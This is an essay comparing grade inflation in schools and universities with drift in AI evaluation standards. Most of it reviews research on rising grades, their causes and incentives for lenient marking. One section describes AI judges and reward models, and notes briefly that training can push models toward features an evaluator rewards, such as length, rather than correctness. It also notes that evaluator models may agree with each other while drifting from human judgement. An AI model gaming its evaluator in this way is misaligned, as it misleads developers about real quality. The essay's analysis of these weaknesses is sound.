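# Grade Inflation as a Precedent for Drift in Evaluation Standards

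## What grade inflation is and why it bears on AI evaluation

Grade inflation is a rise over time in the grade that teachers give to work of the same quality. Most of the research on it concerns schools and universities in the United States. Claybaugh (2025) reports in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that A's rose from 24 percent of all grades at the college in 2005 to 60.2 percent in 2025. People rarely dispute such figures, but they disagree about what the figures mean, because better students and easier marking both produce more A's.

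AI developers face a similar ambiguity. They use AI systems to mark other AI systems' output, train new systems on the marks, and tend to read rising marks as progress. Universities have dealt with grades, and complaints about them, for more than a century, so grade inflation is a reasonable place to look for ideas about how this might go wrong.

### A grading standard is a cut-off

A grading standard is the quality of work a grader requires for a given grade. Morrill (2026), in *Degrading the Grade*, writes it as a cut-off on performance. If τ is the cut-off for an A, and F(τ) is the fraction of the class whose work falls below it, then the share of students who get an A is

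g = 1 − F(τ).

Grade inflation, in its pure form, means that the same work earns a higher grade because the standard has dropped. If an essay is worth 82 points on a fixed scale of quality and the department requires 85 for an A in 1985, the essay gets a B. If the department requires only 80 by 2015, the same essay gets an A.

The formula also shows why a count of A's cannot reveal grade inflation. Suppose the quality of essays follows a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off of 85 gives A's to about 16 percent of the class. Lowering the cut-off to 80 raises that share to 31 percent, but so does keeping the cut-off at 85 while the students improve until their mean is 80. A registrar who has only the transcripts cannot tell which of the two happened.

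### Four reasons why average grades rise

Grades may have risen because students are doing better work. *The Gamut of Grades from A to B* (Harvard Magazine, 2002) reported that in November 2001 Harvard released a letter from Susan Pedersen, its dean for undergraduate education, with thirty pages of graphs on rising grades. According to a commentary from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, Pedersen accepted that some work now got a higher grade than it once would have, but doubted that this was the main cause of the rise. Kohn (2002) made a similar case about selective colleges in *The Dangerous Myth of Grade Inflation*. Kohn has little respect for the SAT, the American admissions test, but pointed out that anyone who trusts it should expect higher grades at these colleges, because the average verbal score of students at private colleges rose from 543 in 1985 to 558 in 1999.

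Graders may have lowered the standard, as the department did in the essay example.

Average grades may also have risen because students moved to courses with higher grades. If one department's grades average 2.8 on the four-point scale and another's 3.4, and students divide evenly between them, the overall grade point average (GPA) is 3.1. If a fifth of all students then switch to the higher-grading department, the GPA becomes 3.22, though no instructor has changed how they grade. Hernández-Julián and Looney (2016), in *Measuring inflation in grades*, used price-indexing methods to measure this effect at a large public university. Sievertsen (2022), in *Assessments in Education*, identifies the university as Clemson. Between 1982 and 2001, about a quarter of the rise in grades there came from shifts in the courses students took. Another quarter came from observably better students, such as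 those with higher SAT scores. Somewhat less than half remained unexplained, and Hernández-Julián and Looney call that remainder "inflation". The label slightly overstates the evidence for inflation, because the remainder reflects everything the data did not capture, including any improvement in teaching.

Finally, students' work may look better even though they have not learned more. Claybaugh, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, describes instructors who replaced high-stakes exams with frequent small assignments because they expected students to retain more. Some found that the assignments were better at rewarding effort than at measuring performance, and left students believing they had mastered material they had not. Grades can then rise even if the instructor keeps the same cut-off, because the work no longer reliably shows what the student knows.

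Definitions of grade inflation differ on whether to include these cases. *Evaluation and the Academy* (Rosovsky and Hartley, 2002) defines it as an upward shift in GPA over an extended period without a corresponding increase in student achievement. This definition includes both migration to easier departments and hollow work. The narrower definition, a higher grade for work of the same quality, covers only lowered standards. It is more useful here because each cause calls for a different remedy.

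Two checks help separate the causes. Today's graders can re-mark an old essay, and the old and new cohorts can take the same exam. Both checks use a fixed reference, a measure that doesn't change when the graders' standards do.

| Cause of the rise | Old essay, marked again today | Identical exam, both cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Better work | Same grade | Higher scores |
| Lower standard | Higher grade | Same scores |
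| Students move to easier-graded courses | Same grade within each course | Same scores |
| Work looks better without more learning | Same grade | Same scores |

Course-by-course averages can distinguish course-switching from hollow work, which neither check does. Switching raises the overall average but leaves the average in each course roughly unchanged. Institutions usually have several of these causes at once.

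### Compression

Grades, unlike prices, cannot rise forever. Education Week (1996) argued that "grade compression" would be a more accurate name for the whole problem, because a D can become a C and a C can become a B, but there is no higher grade for an A to become. Grade compression is the bunching of grades near the top of the scale, so that they separate students less. Suppose three students have GPAs of 3.0, 3.6 and 3.9 on a scale that ends at 4.0, and every grader becomes half a point more generous. The students now have 3.5, 4.0 and 4.0, and readers of their transcripts can no longer tell that the third student did better than the second.

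Grade inflation and grade compression are not interchangeable terms. Sievertsen notes that "compression" does not specify a direction, since grades could in principle bunch at the bottom. Compression can also occur without inflation. If good teaching brings a whole class to mastery, a grader whose standard has not changed will give everyone an A. A working group at Harvard College (2023) relied on this distinction in its *Report on Grading*, which called compression at the college undeniable but declined to infer inflation from it.

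Two years later, Claybaugh did argue that grades must be inflated as well as compressed unless three-fifths of all student work is exceptional, since Harvard's guidelines reserve the A for work of "exceptional quality". Her argument depends on whether "exceptional" means relative to this year's classmates or by an absolute standard, which the guidelines don't specify. Three-fifths of students can't plausibly be exceptional relative to their classmates, but a very strong student body might produce that much exceptional work by an absolute standard.

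### Drift without identifiable errors

Tyner and Gershenson (2020), in *Conceptualizing Grade Inflation*, distinguish static from dynamic grade inflation. Static grade inflation means that grades overstate performance at a fixed point in time. For example, among North Carolina students who received a B in Algebra I, 36 percent failed to reach the "proficient" level on the state's end-of-course exam. One can call those B's too generous without knowing how teachers graded a decade earlier. Dynamic grade inflation is a change over time in the relationship between grades and performance.

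Confusing a change in leniency with its level leads to mistakes. Earlier research had found that grading loosened in North Carolina's more affluent schools and hardly at all in poorer ones, and many readers concluded that affluent schools were more lenient. Tyner and Gershenson showed that affluent schools had been stricter and were only catching up. For a student with a near-average exam score, attending a poorer school raised the chance of an A by more than ten percentage points in 2005 and by about two in 2016.

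Standard drift is a gradual change in the standard an evaluator applies, while the scale and its written definitions stay the same. In the essay example, the cut-off fell from 85 to 80 over thirty years. Spread evenly, that is a sixth of a point a year, and two markers commonly disagree about the same essay by far more than that. An auditor who took the essay to three colleagues would get three B's in 1985 and three A's in 2015. Each grade is defensible by the practice of its year, and the change cannot be traced to a mistake in any one year. Claybaugh likewise blames neither the Harvard students who pursue A's nor the faculty who award them, and describes both as behaving reasonably within their system.

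Kohn objects that talk of inflated grades naively assumes each piece of work deserves a "true grade." The objection has some force against claims of static inflation, which need a correct level for comparison. Claims of drift require only that graders in two periods would give the same essay different grades, whichever grade one thinks is right.

Kohn's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. He wrote in 2002 that nobody had ever demonstrated that students get A's for work that used to get B's or C's, and in 2023 the Harvard working group still thought this would be difficult to prove. Outside the classroom, this kind of drift is sometimes easy to demonstrate. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated research ideas in two waves, with one unchanged idea appearing in both. New AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher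 in the second wave, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44. After correcting for the drift, the researchers estimated the improvement at −0.156 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454. The interval is wide and the correction relies on a single idea, so a modest real gain remains possible.

Morrill questions whether a rising average does any harm, since employers get used to new grading norms much as shoppers get used to new prices. In this view, grades become a poor signal when they are inconsistent at a given moment, as when one instructor at North Carolina State University gave A's to 17 percent of a microeconomics class in spring 2025 and another, teaching the same course that semester, gave them to more than 80 percent. Morrill's point seems right as long as everyone who reads the grades knows the current norms. It fails once grades reach the top of the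 scale, and wherever a rule sets a fixed number, such as a minimum GPA for a prize, that isn't adjusted as grades change.

### An old complaint

In 1894 Harvard's Committee on Raising the Standard protested that instructors sometimes gave an A "for work of no very high merit" and a B for work little better than mediocre. Letter grades were still new. Princeton University Archives' *Grading at Princeton University* (2016) dates the first known reference to a letter grade to 1883, when a Harvard student was said to have made a B. In 1885 Harvard's president reported that the faculty had replaced fine-grained percentage marks with five broad groups, partly in the hope that students would compete less for marks.

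Kohn cites the committee's 1894 complaint to play down the modern alarm, arguing that people have always grumbled that A's come too easily. But the complaint is equally consistent with A's having become easier to get all along. Harry Lewis, another Harvard dean, calculated that grades there rose as much between 1930 and 1966 as in the decades after 1967, so the rise is at least older than the usual story about the Vietnam War suggests. The complaint can't settle the question because it concerns the level of grades when letter grades were still new, and the passage that later writers quote doesn't compare them with any fixed standard. A grader's impression that standards are lax is therefore poor evidence of whether they have changed.

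### How an evaluator pipeline works

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers improve one partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) notes that human scorers are costly and in limited supply. Developers have therefore handed much of the scoring to other models.

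In an evaluator pipeline, a model produces answers to a question, an evaluator scores them, and a training procedure alters the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. The evaluator may be an AI judge, which is a language model that reads the answers against written criteria and returns a score or picks the better of two. It may also be a reward model, which developers train to predict how good an output is, typically from earlier comparisons. Optimization pressure is how strongly this training, or any selection among models, favours whatever the evaluator scores highly.

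Evaluation becomes circular when one evaluator's verdicts help to build the next. Silva and colleagues describe a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which a single model answers questions, judges its own answers, and then judges those judgements. The judgements it ranks higher become training data for its future judging. The method raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that also uses an AI judge, from 22.9 to 39.4 percent.

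All four causes of rising grades have counterparts in AI evaluation. Scores may rise because the answers are better, the evaluator has become more lenient, the mix of questions has become easier, or the answers have gained features the evaluator rewards, such as length, without becoming more correct. Whenever the evaluator has such a weakness, training pushes directly towards that last outcome, because it optimizes only the score.

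Keeping the rules fixed can cause trouble in evaluation pipelines too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a team replaces its AI judge with a newer version but keeps the same prompts and passing score. In one such swap, the new judge gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the top-ranked selection changed. This shift is sudden and standard drift is gradual, but in both cases the same score no longer means what it did before.

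### What a precedent can supply

Researchers have connected grade inflation and AI evaluation before. *Strategic Evaluation* (2023) treats grade inflation as one instance of the general problem of evaluators who have their own interests. Such a precedent can suggest mechanisms for drift, and a specific enough mechanism gives a testable prediction. For example, if AI judges inherit leniency from the verdicts they train on, later judges should give higher marks to a stored set of old answers than earlier ones did.

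Engineers already have a way to run that check, equivalent to marking the old essay again. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes giving an AI judge the same set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Neither the items nor the labels change, so any movement in the scores must come from the judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that, like the three agreeing colleagues, models that evaluate other models' evaluations can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement, so their agreement is not sufficient validation.

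Evidence about professors cannot show that AI evaluators drift. Many of the pressures on instructors, such as enrolments and tenure, have no obvious equivalent for an AI judge. An AI judge's standard also changes only when someone retrains it, replaces it or rewrites its instructions.

Evaluation standards could drift in either direction. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that people comparing pairs of unchanged AI models grew stricter over time. The share of "both are bad" verdicts rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with enough votes, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 percentage points a month. Anyone watching a single model's ratings would have concluded that it was getting worse. When the researchers subtracted the trend measured on the other unchanged models, the average rise shrank to 0.19 points a month.

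## Evidence that grades rose faster than learning

### How much grades have risen

The share of A's at Harvard College rose from 24 to 60.2 percent, and was about halfway through that rise in 2015, at 40.3 percent. Claybaugh describes a slow rise in the early 2010s, a faster one later in the decade, a jump in the year of remote teaching and a flattening since. In 2025 a student needed a GPA of 3.989 to graduate *summa cum laude* (with highest honours). A student who took four courses in each of eight semesters could get only one A-minus and still qualify.

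The national rise is smaller. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) reports that average GPA has risen since the mid-1980s by 0.48 points in US high schools and 0.35 points in US colleges. The college increase is slightly more than the difference between a B and a B-plus.

In England the usual measure is the share of graduates who receive a first, the highest class of degree. It rose from 15.5 percent in 2010–11 to 37.4 percent in 2020–21, then fell to 32.8 percent a year later, according to BBC News' *Top degrees fall for the first time in a decade*. By 2023–24 it was 28.8 percent, according to the Office for Students' *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*. Graduates are unlikely to have become that much weaker in three years. Universities UK, which represents 140 institutions, said at the time that universities were "rowing back" on increases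 from the pandemic, so at least some of the change came from how universities award degrees.

The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, also tries to estimate how much of the rise can be explained by changes in the student body since 2010–11. Its model leaves nearly 40 percent of the firsts in 2023–24 unexplained, which means universities awarded about two-thirds more firsts than the model predicts. The unexplained firsts account for roughly 11 percentage points of a total rise of about 13, so the model attributes very little of the rise to the student characteristics it includes. Times Higher Education's *Rise in firsts at some English providers ‘unexplained’, warns OfS* (2026) put the excess at about 40 percent more firsts than expected, which is a smaller claim.

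An unexplained rise in grades may still be deserved. Kernohan (2026), writing for the higher education site Wonkhe, complains that the model controls only for age, entry qualifications and subject, and treats 2010–11 as a perfect year. Any improvement in teaching or effort since then counts as unexplained. The model could also understate inflation, because entry qualifications are themselves grades. If schools have become more lenient, the model predicts degree results that are too high for recent students and counts some real inflation as explained.

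Like any count of A's, these figures are compatible with a constant standard.

### Comparing students who are alike

To get further, researchers compare students from different years who are alike in other respects. In its simplest form the comparison is a regression:

grade = a + b × year + c × (student and course characteristics) + error.

Here b is the yearly rise in grades among students with the same characteristics. If grades rose because students arrived better prepared, b should shrink towards zero once the equation includes their preparation. If b barely changes, the kinds of preparation that the researchers could measure were not the reason.

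The most thorough work of this kind is *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* by Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022), who set out to explain a rise in graduation rates. The share of US students who graduated within six years rose from 52.0 percent among those who entered college in 1991 to 59.7 percent among 2010 entrants, although most of the usual influences should have lowered it. A larger share of high school graduates went on to college, so the average entrant was less prepared. College also became more expensive, and over the longer run students studied less and spent more time in paid work. Rising grades seemed to be the missing explanation, since students with higher first-year grades are more likely to finish and most colleges dismiss students whose GPA stays below a threshold.

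The first comparison used two national surveys, which followed the high school classes of 1992 and 2004 into college. Between the two classes, the average first-year GPA rose from 2.44 to 2.65, while the average entrant's position on a maths test taken before college fell from the 59th percentile to the 56th. Controlling for test scores, family background and type of college widened the gap in grades from 0.21 points to about 0.3, because the later students' characteristics predicted lower grades. Controls for advanced high school courses, such as calculus and physics, made little difference.

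The rise in first-year GPA statistically accounted for 95 percent of the increase in graduation between the two surveys. Denning and colleagues caution against reading that number as a causal effect. First-year grades depend partly on which college a student attends and on many other factors that also affect graduation.

National surveys contain only coarse information about students, so the researchers used registrars' records from nine large public universities, including Clemson, Purdue and Florida, for students who entered between 1990 and 2000. First-year GPA rose by 0.019 points a year. Controlling for demographics, home zip code and university barely changed the trend. The researchers then added a separate term for each SAT maths score and each SAT verbal score at each university, and the trend fell to 0.014. About three-quarters of the rise therefore remains when comparing students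 with the same test scores.

Adding each student's major and first-semester courses still left 0.014. This is a little surprising, because Hernández-Julián and Looney found that shifts between courses accounted for about a quarter of the rise at Clemson. But they studied all undergraduate courses over two decades, whereas these figures cover only the first year, when students have had less time to move into departments that grade generously.

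The SAT measures what students knew before college. If the nine universities had become better at teaching, equally prepared students would have earned higher grades without any change in standards. Ruling that out requires a measure of what students learned at college.

### The same exam, a higher grade

Denning and colleagues found such a measure at a public liberal arts college they do not name. First-year students there have a required curriculum, and everyone in a given course takes the same final exam. The researchers had course grades and exam scores for students who entered between 2001 and 2012, about 139,000 grades in all.

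Across all first-year courses, grades rose by 0.025 points a year. Among students of similar background in the same courses, they rose by 0.024. Among students who also had the same final exam scores, they rose by 0.021. Better exam performance therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the 0.024-point rise.

This comparison fails if the exams became harder, since the same score would then reflect more knowledge. The researchers surveyed the faculty in charge of the courses, and 86 percent replied. None thought the exams had gotten harder, 58 percent thought the difficulty had stayed about the same or fallen, and the rest could not say or did not answer. If the exams became easier, the true loosening was larger than 0.021, because a student with the same score in a later year knew less.

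Two required science courses offered a cleaner test. The researchers reviewed every final exam from 2001 to 2012 question by question. In each course, nine of the twelve exams were identical to one from another year. Machines or teams of graders marked the exams, so an individual instructor had little chance to score them generously. Among students with the same score on the same version of the exam, course grades still rose by 0.053 to 0.060 points a year, depending on the method.

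| Grades compared | What the comparison holds constant | Rise per year (grade points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine public universities, first-year GPA | Nothing | 0.019 |
| | Background, home area, university | 0.018 |
| | The above and SAT scores | 0.014 |
| | The above, major and first-semester courses | 0.014 |
| Liberal arts college, all first-year courses | Nothing | 0.025 |
| | Course and background | 0.024 |
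| | The above and final exam score | 0.021 |
| Liberal arts college, two science courses | Course, background and final exam score | 0.060 |
| | The above and exact version of the exam | 0.053 |
| | Same score on the same version | 0.060 |

A rise of 0.053 to 0.060 grade points a year adds up to about 0.6 points over the eleven years between the first and last cohorts. A student whose exam score corresponded to a B in 2001 would have received close to an A-minus with the same score in 2012.

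If students passed the repeated exams down to their successors, the result would be stronger, because later students would have reached a given score with less knowledge of the subject. They received higher grades anyway.

A more serious problem is that the final exam counted for only 20 to 26 percent of the course grade. The rise must have come largely from the rest, such as coursework and earlier tests. Perhaps students did get better at those, though they would have had to do so without getting better at a comprehensive exam on the same material. This could happen if, for example, they got more help with their homework. Their coursework would then have improved without their learning more, so grades would have risen faster than learning even if the instructors' standard had not changed.

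Denning and colleagues conclude that grading standards relaxed. Their exam evidence nearly rules out better learning and easier courses as explanations. It does less to show whether graders lowered their standards or coursework only looked better. Distinguishing the two would require re-marking old assignments.

The study also covers only one college. The researchers note that its grades and graduation rates moved much as they did in the national surveys, which is some reason to generalise. But the trend in the two science courses was almost three times as steep as the average across all first-year courses, so the most rigorous estimate probably isn't typical even of that college.

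### High schools and national tests

American high schools offer much more data but weaker comparisons. Denning and colleagues (2026) mainly study how lenient teachers affect students' later lives, but they also compare grades with test scores in Los Angeles and Maryland. In Los Angeles, the average GPA rose from 2.25 to 2.45 between 2004 and 2013. It rose by 0.23 among students who scored close to the average on a state test and by 0.34 among those who scored more than three standard deviations above the mean.

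This comparison differs from the exam comparison at the liberal arts college because the researchers standardised test scores within each grade and year, so an "average" student is one who was average that year. If students across the district had learned more, the average student of 2013 would have known more than the average student of 2004 and might have deserved the extra 0.23 points. The researchers argue that the top students, whose grades rose the most, are unlikely to have improved much. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it against a fixed reference.

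Maryland's grades followed a very similar trend from 2013 to 2023. Test scores there are even harder to compare over time, because the state replaced its high school tests in 2014 and again in 2022.

College admissions tests have a more stable scale. Zhang and Sanchez (2013) and Sanchez and Moore (2022) compared high school grades with ACT scores. Denning and colleagues cite both studies as finding that grading had become more lenient, and cite Sanchez and Moore as evidence that test scores have not risen as fast as grades. But students who take an admissions test are not a random sample, and if more students take it over time, the average score can stagnate even while schools improve.

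The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, avoids this problem by testing a representative sample of students. Denning and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that the maths and reading scores of 17-year-olds had hardly changed since the 1970s. NAEP results have no consequences for the students who take the test, so a decline in effort could hide a gain in knowledge. Blagg and Chingos (2016) examined that possibility, along with changes in who stays in school and in how well the test matches the curriculum, and concluded that the stagnation was real. International tests of 15-year-olds show no American gains either. Claybaugh notes that high school seniors' reading scores were lower in 2024 than in 2015.

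The national average makes it hard to believe that high school students earned an extra half a grade point by learning more, at least in reading and maths, although it cannot show that any particular teacher lowered a standard.

### Evidence on the other side

Pattison, Grodsky and Muller (2013), in *Is the Sky Falling?*, used nationally representative samples to study grades in the decades after 1972. They found that grades rose at high schools but fell at four-year colleges, particularly selective ones. They also objected to treating a higher GPA as inflation in itself, arguing that what matters is whether grades still carry information about students.

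Much of the disagreement between Denning and colleagues and Pattison and colleagues arises because they mostly described different periods. Denning and colleagues cite Rojstaczer and Healy, who collected grades from many colleges and found little change between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, followed by a significant increase. The national comparison in their 2022 paper begins with the class of 1992, just as grades start to rise. Pattison and colleagues published in 2013, and government researchers did not collect the college transcripts of the class of 2004 until that year.

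The finding by Pattison and colleagues is good evidence against the idea that college grades have only ever gone up, but weaker evidence that standards held. A falling average is as ambiguous as a rising one, because when colleges admit a larger share of each generation, the average grade can drop even if instructors grade more leniently.

The evidence on study time is also less clear than critics of grade inflation suggest. Babcock and Marks (2011) found that American college students studied for fewer hours in 2003 than in 1961, and that neither demographics nor SAT scores explained much of the decline. If students did less work and got higher grades, that would suggest standards fell. But at Harvard, the time students reported spending on each course outside class rose about 14 percent, from 5.55 hours a week in 2015 to 6.30 in 2025. They were also taking more courses. The share who took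 exactly four a semester fell from 83 to 73 percent, and nearly all the others took five or more.

Many of Harvard's faculty believe the opposite. In a survey by the student newspaper, 69 percent of those who replied agreed at least somewhat that students do not sufficiently prioritise their coursework. The students' figures are self-reported, but the faculty are guessing about something they do not see, so the students are probably the better source.

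Some of the additional A's at Harvard may therefore reflect additional work. It is difficult to say how many, because hours measure effort, not results. Claybaugh reports that students now struggle with readings that students ten years earlier handled easily, and a student who reads more slowly will also report more hours. She concludes that the problem at Harvard is grading, not workload.

Students' preparation also changed, in different directions at different colleges. In the national surveys, the average entrant became less prepared, which makes the rise in grades harder to justify. At the nine public universities, students' SAT scores accounted for about a quarter of the rise. Stronger applicants may account for a larger share at some selective colleges, but the studies of public universities can't show whether they do.

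### Generative AI and better-looking work

Coursework had become a weak point in grading before chatbots could write it. *Ten-year analysis finds striking differences in grade inflation across subject areas* (2026), published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, presents Freddie Pflanz's comparison of British degree results by subject from 2015 to 2025. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation ‘weaker’ in subjects with more in-person exams* (2026) reports that top degrees increased less in subjects such as economics and physics than in performing arts or computing, and that the increase was weaker where students sat more exams in person. Most of that decade came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, students have been able to hand in much better work without knowing any more, and several studies have tried to measure how far this has raised grades.

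Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, examined about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, for autumn semesters from 2018 to 2025. He used each course's syllabus from just before ChatGPT's release to measure the share of its tasks that consisted of writing or coding, where AI systems were strongest. Before 2022, grades followed similar trends in courses with many such tasks and courses with few. After 2022, the share of A's rose by 13 percentage points more in the courses with many such tasks, and GPA rose by 0.12 points more.

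Those figures compare a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks with a course that has none. In the average course, such tasks were 24 percent of the total, which implies an increase of about 3 percentage points. The share of A's across the sample rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025.

If AI had raised grades by helping students learn, Chirikov reasoned, students should do better in supervised exams as well as at home. He split the courses by how much homework counted towards the grade. Exposure to AI raised the share of A's by a statistically insignificant 1.7 points in courses where homework counted for little, and the effect was 16 points larger where it counted for a lot. He also checked courses with many oral presentations, where AI helps less, and found no effect.

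Chirikov calls this a new mechanism of grade inflation and stresses that it can operate even if instructors' standards stay the same. Under the narrower definition used here, an A for an essay written by a language model is not inflation if the same essay would have earned an A in 2015. But Chirikov did not observe instructors' standards. If instructors in homework-heavy writing courses also became more lenient after 2022, perhaps because they could not prove who had written the work, the grades would look much the same.

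Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, likewise found that grades at an Israeli university were higher and closer together in courses where students could use AI for graded work. The gains went mainly to weaker students, whereas in Texas most of the change was from A-minus and B-plus to A.

A third group, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), is more sceptical. Their paper, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, uses the records of a public university in the Midwest, with 1.2 million course enrolments in the main sample. They measured how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work in 2019, before the pandemic moved teaching online. Their main difficulty is that the pandemic also changed grades in these courses, and no clean interval separated its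 end from the arrival of ChatGPT.

They deal with this by estimating the AI effect under two extreme assumptions. Between 2020 and 2022, grades in fully unsupervised courses slipped by 0.060 points relative to fully supervised ones. Suppose that without ChatGPT a share λ of this gap would have persisted after 2022. The effect of AI is then

0.010 + 0.060λ.

If the pandemic's influence vanished (λ = 0), AI raised grades by 0.010 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If it persisted in full (λ = 1), AI raised them by about 0.07 points, which is statistically significant. The data do not show which value of λ is right, so the researchers call the effect "non-robust". Under either assumption, they can rule out an effect larger than about 0.11 points, less than half the distance from a B-minus to a B.

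They also checked whether grades had become less informative. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT earned, on average, 0.21 more grade points than others in the same course. If AI now did the work for weak and strong students alike, this link should have weakened most in courses with a lot of unsupervised work. It weakened somewhat across the university, but not detectably more in those courses.

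The disagreement with the earlier studies is smaller than it sounds. When Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put all three sets of estimates on a common scale, theirs were generally lower but mostly not statistically distinguishable from the others. They also note that the Israeli results are no longer statistically significant under the strictest comparisons. The Texas result is harder to dismiss, because the contrast between homework and supervised exams is what one would expect if students were handing in AI-written work. The best reading for now is that generative AI has raised some grades modestly, mostly through better-looking work, and that nobody has shown it to have lowered instructors' standards.

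ChatGPT also came too late to account for most of the rise. Before the pandemic, grades at the Midwestern university were already rising by about 0.03 points a year. The liberal arts students who got higher grades for the same exam scores had all entered by 2012, a decade before ChatGPT was released.

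## Incentives that push instructors and schools towards leniency

If instructors have lowered their standards, one likely reason is that a higher grade pleases the student immediately, while most of the harm falls on the employers and admissions officers who read the transcript years later. Schools have a similar incentive, since good grades help their graduates find jobs. Economists have modelled both incentives, and other researchers have tested some of the assumptions, with mixed results.

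### Pressures on the instructor

In the summer of 2025, Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education surveyed faculty who directed undergraduate programmes or taught large introductory courses. According to Claybaugh, about half said they could not award the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. One said that awarding those grades felt possible only after tenure.

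They gave several reasons. Instructors without tenure fear losing a job or a promotion over low scores on student evaluations. Tenured professors worry more about enrolment, because full courses guarantee teaching work for their graduate students and may win the department new faculty positions. Some students dispute their grades, and some advisers take up their cases. These students are used to doing well. The class that entered in 2025 had a median high school GPA of 3.89. The college added to the pressure by reminding faculty for about a decade that many students were poorly prepared, stressed or dealing with trouble at home. Many instructors did not know how else to help, so they became more lenient.

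When people are asked why they do something they disapprove of, they tend to blame their circumstances, so the survey is better evidence of what instructors believe than of what affects grades.

Careful grading is also hard work. In Franz's (2010) model, one of several economic models that Morrill reviews, professors inflate grades simply so that students will stop pestering them.

### Morrill's model of the instructor

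Morrill's own model combines evaluations, enrolment and the labour of grading. An instructor chooses g, the share of the class that gets an A. Everyone in the department knows which share would be best for students, and Morrill sets it at one-half to keep the algebra simple. The instructor's payoff is

U(g) = −(μ/2)(g − ½)² + αg − δγg − θg(1 − g).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | Share of the class that gets an A |
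| μ | Conscientiousness, or how much the instructor minds departing from the best standard |
| α | What the instructor gains from the better evaluations that more A's bring |
| δ | How strongly enrolment responds to more A's |
| γ | What each extra student costs the instructor (negative if the instructor wants a larger class) |
| θ | How costly the instructor finds careful grading |
| b = α − δγ | The private pull towards leniency |
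| λ = μ − 2θ | Net restraint |

The last term of the payoff reflects how hard it is to grade. Grading is easy when almost everyone deserves an A or almost no one does, because few students are near the cut-off. It is hardest when the class splits evenly. The term therefore includes g(1 − g), which equals 0.25 when half the class gets an A and 0.09 when 90 percent do.

The instructor's best choice is the point where a slightly higher g would bring no further gain. Setting the derivative of U to zero gives

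−(μ − 2θ)(g − ½) + b = 0,

and therefore

g = ½ + b/λ.

As the share of A's moves away from one-half, the instructor's resistance from conscience grows at a rate of μ, but the saving in work offsets this at a rate of 2θ. The net resistance grows at a rate of λ = μ − 2θ. The formula applies when λ is positive and b lies between −λ/2 and λ/2. If the pull b is stronger in either direction, the instructor gives A's to everyone or to no one.

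For an instructor with b = 0.1 and μ = 0.6, if grading takes no work (θ = 0), then λ = 0.6 and 67 percent of the class gets an A. If θ = 0.15, then λ falls to 0.3 and the share rises to 83 percent. The instructor cares as much about evaluations and enrolment as before, but the work of grading has halved the restraint (λ), which doubles the share's distance from one-half.

The model also allows for harsh graders. A professor near retirement may care little about evaluations and prefer a small class, which makes b negative. With b = −0.1 and θ = 0.15, only 17 percent of the class gets an A. A colleague with b = 0.1 and the same θ would give 83 percent A's, and the difference is close to the gap between the two microeconomics sections at North Carolina State. This match doesn't confirm the model, since other values of b and λ would reproduce other gaps just as well.

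Incentives of this kind therefore do not necessarily inflate grades on average. If as many instructors lean towards harshness as towards leniency, and equally far, the department's average stays at one-half. Morrill cares more about the spread than the average, and uses the model mainly to argue for penalising instructors who stray from their department's norm. The model explains inflation only with the added assumption that b is usually positive.

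Morrill notes that if the best share of A's is anything other than the assumed one-half, the work of grading pushes every instructor towards the nearer extreme. Instructors would save work by giving fewer A's if the best share were 30 percent, and more if it were 70 percent. The work of grading therefore adds to the upward pressure in a department that already considers a large majority of A's to be right.

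### Do student evaluations reward leniency?

The model assumes that generous grades improve an instructor's evaluations. This is difficult to test because students who are taught well can earn high grades without any leniency and also rate their instructor highly.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided some of these difficulties by using records from the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students at random to sections of its core courses, so popular professors don't get better students. In introductory calculus, every section takes the same exams, and a different professor marks each question for all students. Professors therefore have almost no opportunity to mark their own students generously.

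The researchers measured how well each professor's students did in calculus and in later required courses that build on it. Professors' rankings on student evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with their rankings on calculus results and −0.31 with their rankings on later results. The professor who ranked last on later results ranked sixth on evaluations.

Morrill cites this study to support the claim that universities reward leniency, but it supports the claim only indirectly, because Carrell and West did not observe any lenient markers. Students gave better evaluations to professors under whom they scored well, and those professors could not have produced the scores by marking leniently. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have kept closer to the material on the exam. The results suggest that students like doing well in a course, which would give a lenient marker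 some reason to expect good evaluations.

The negative link with later learning may not hold everywhere. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) studied the US Naval Academy, which also assigned students to instructors at random. It found that instructors who raised their students' scores on common exams also raised those students' performance in the next course. But *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014), which used random assignment at Bocconi University in Milan, came closer to the Air Force result. It measured teachers' effectiveness by their students' performance in later courses and found that the more effective teachers received worse evaluations. Morrill adds that in the same study teachers who gave higher grades received better evaluations.

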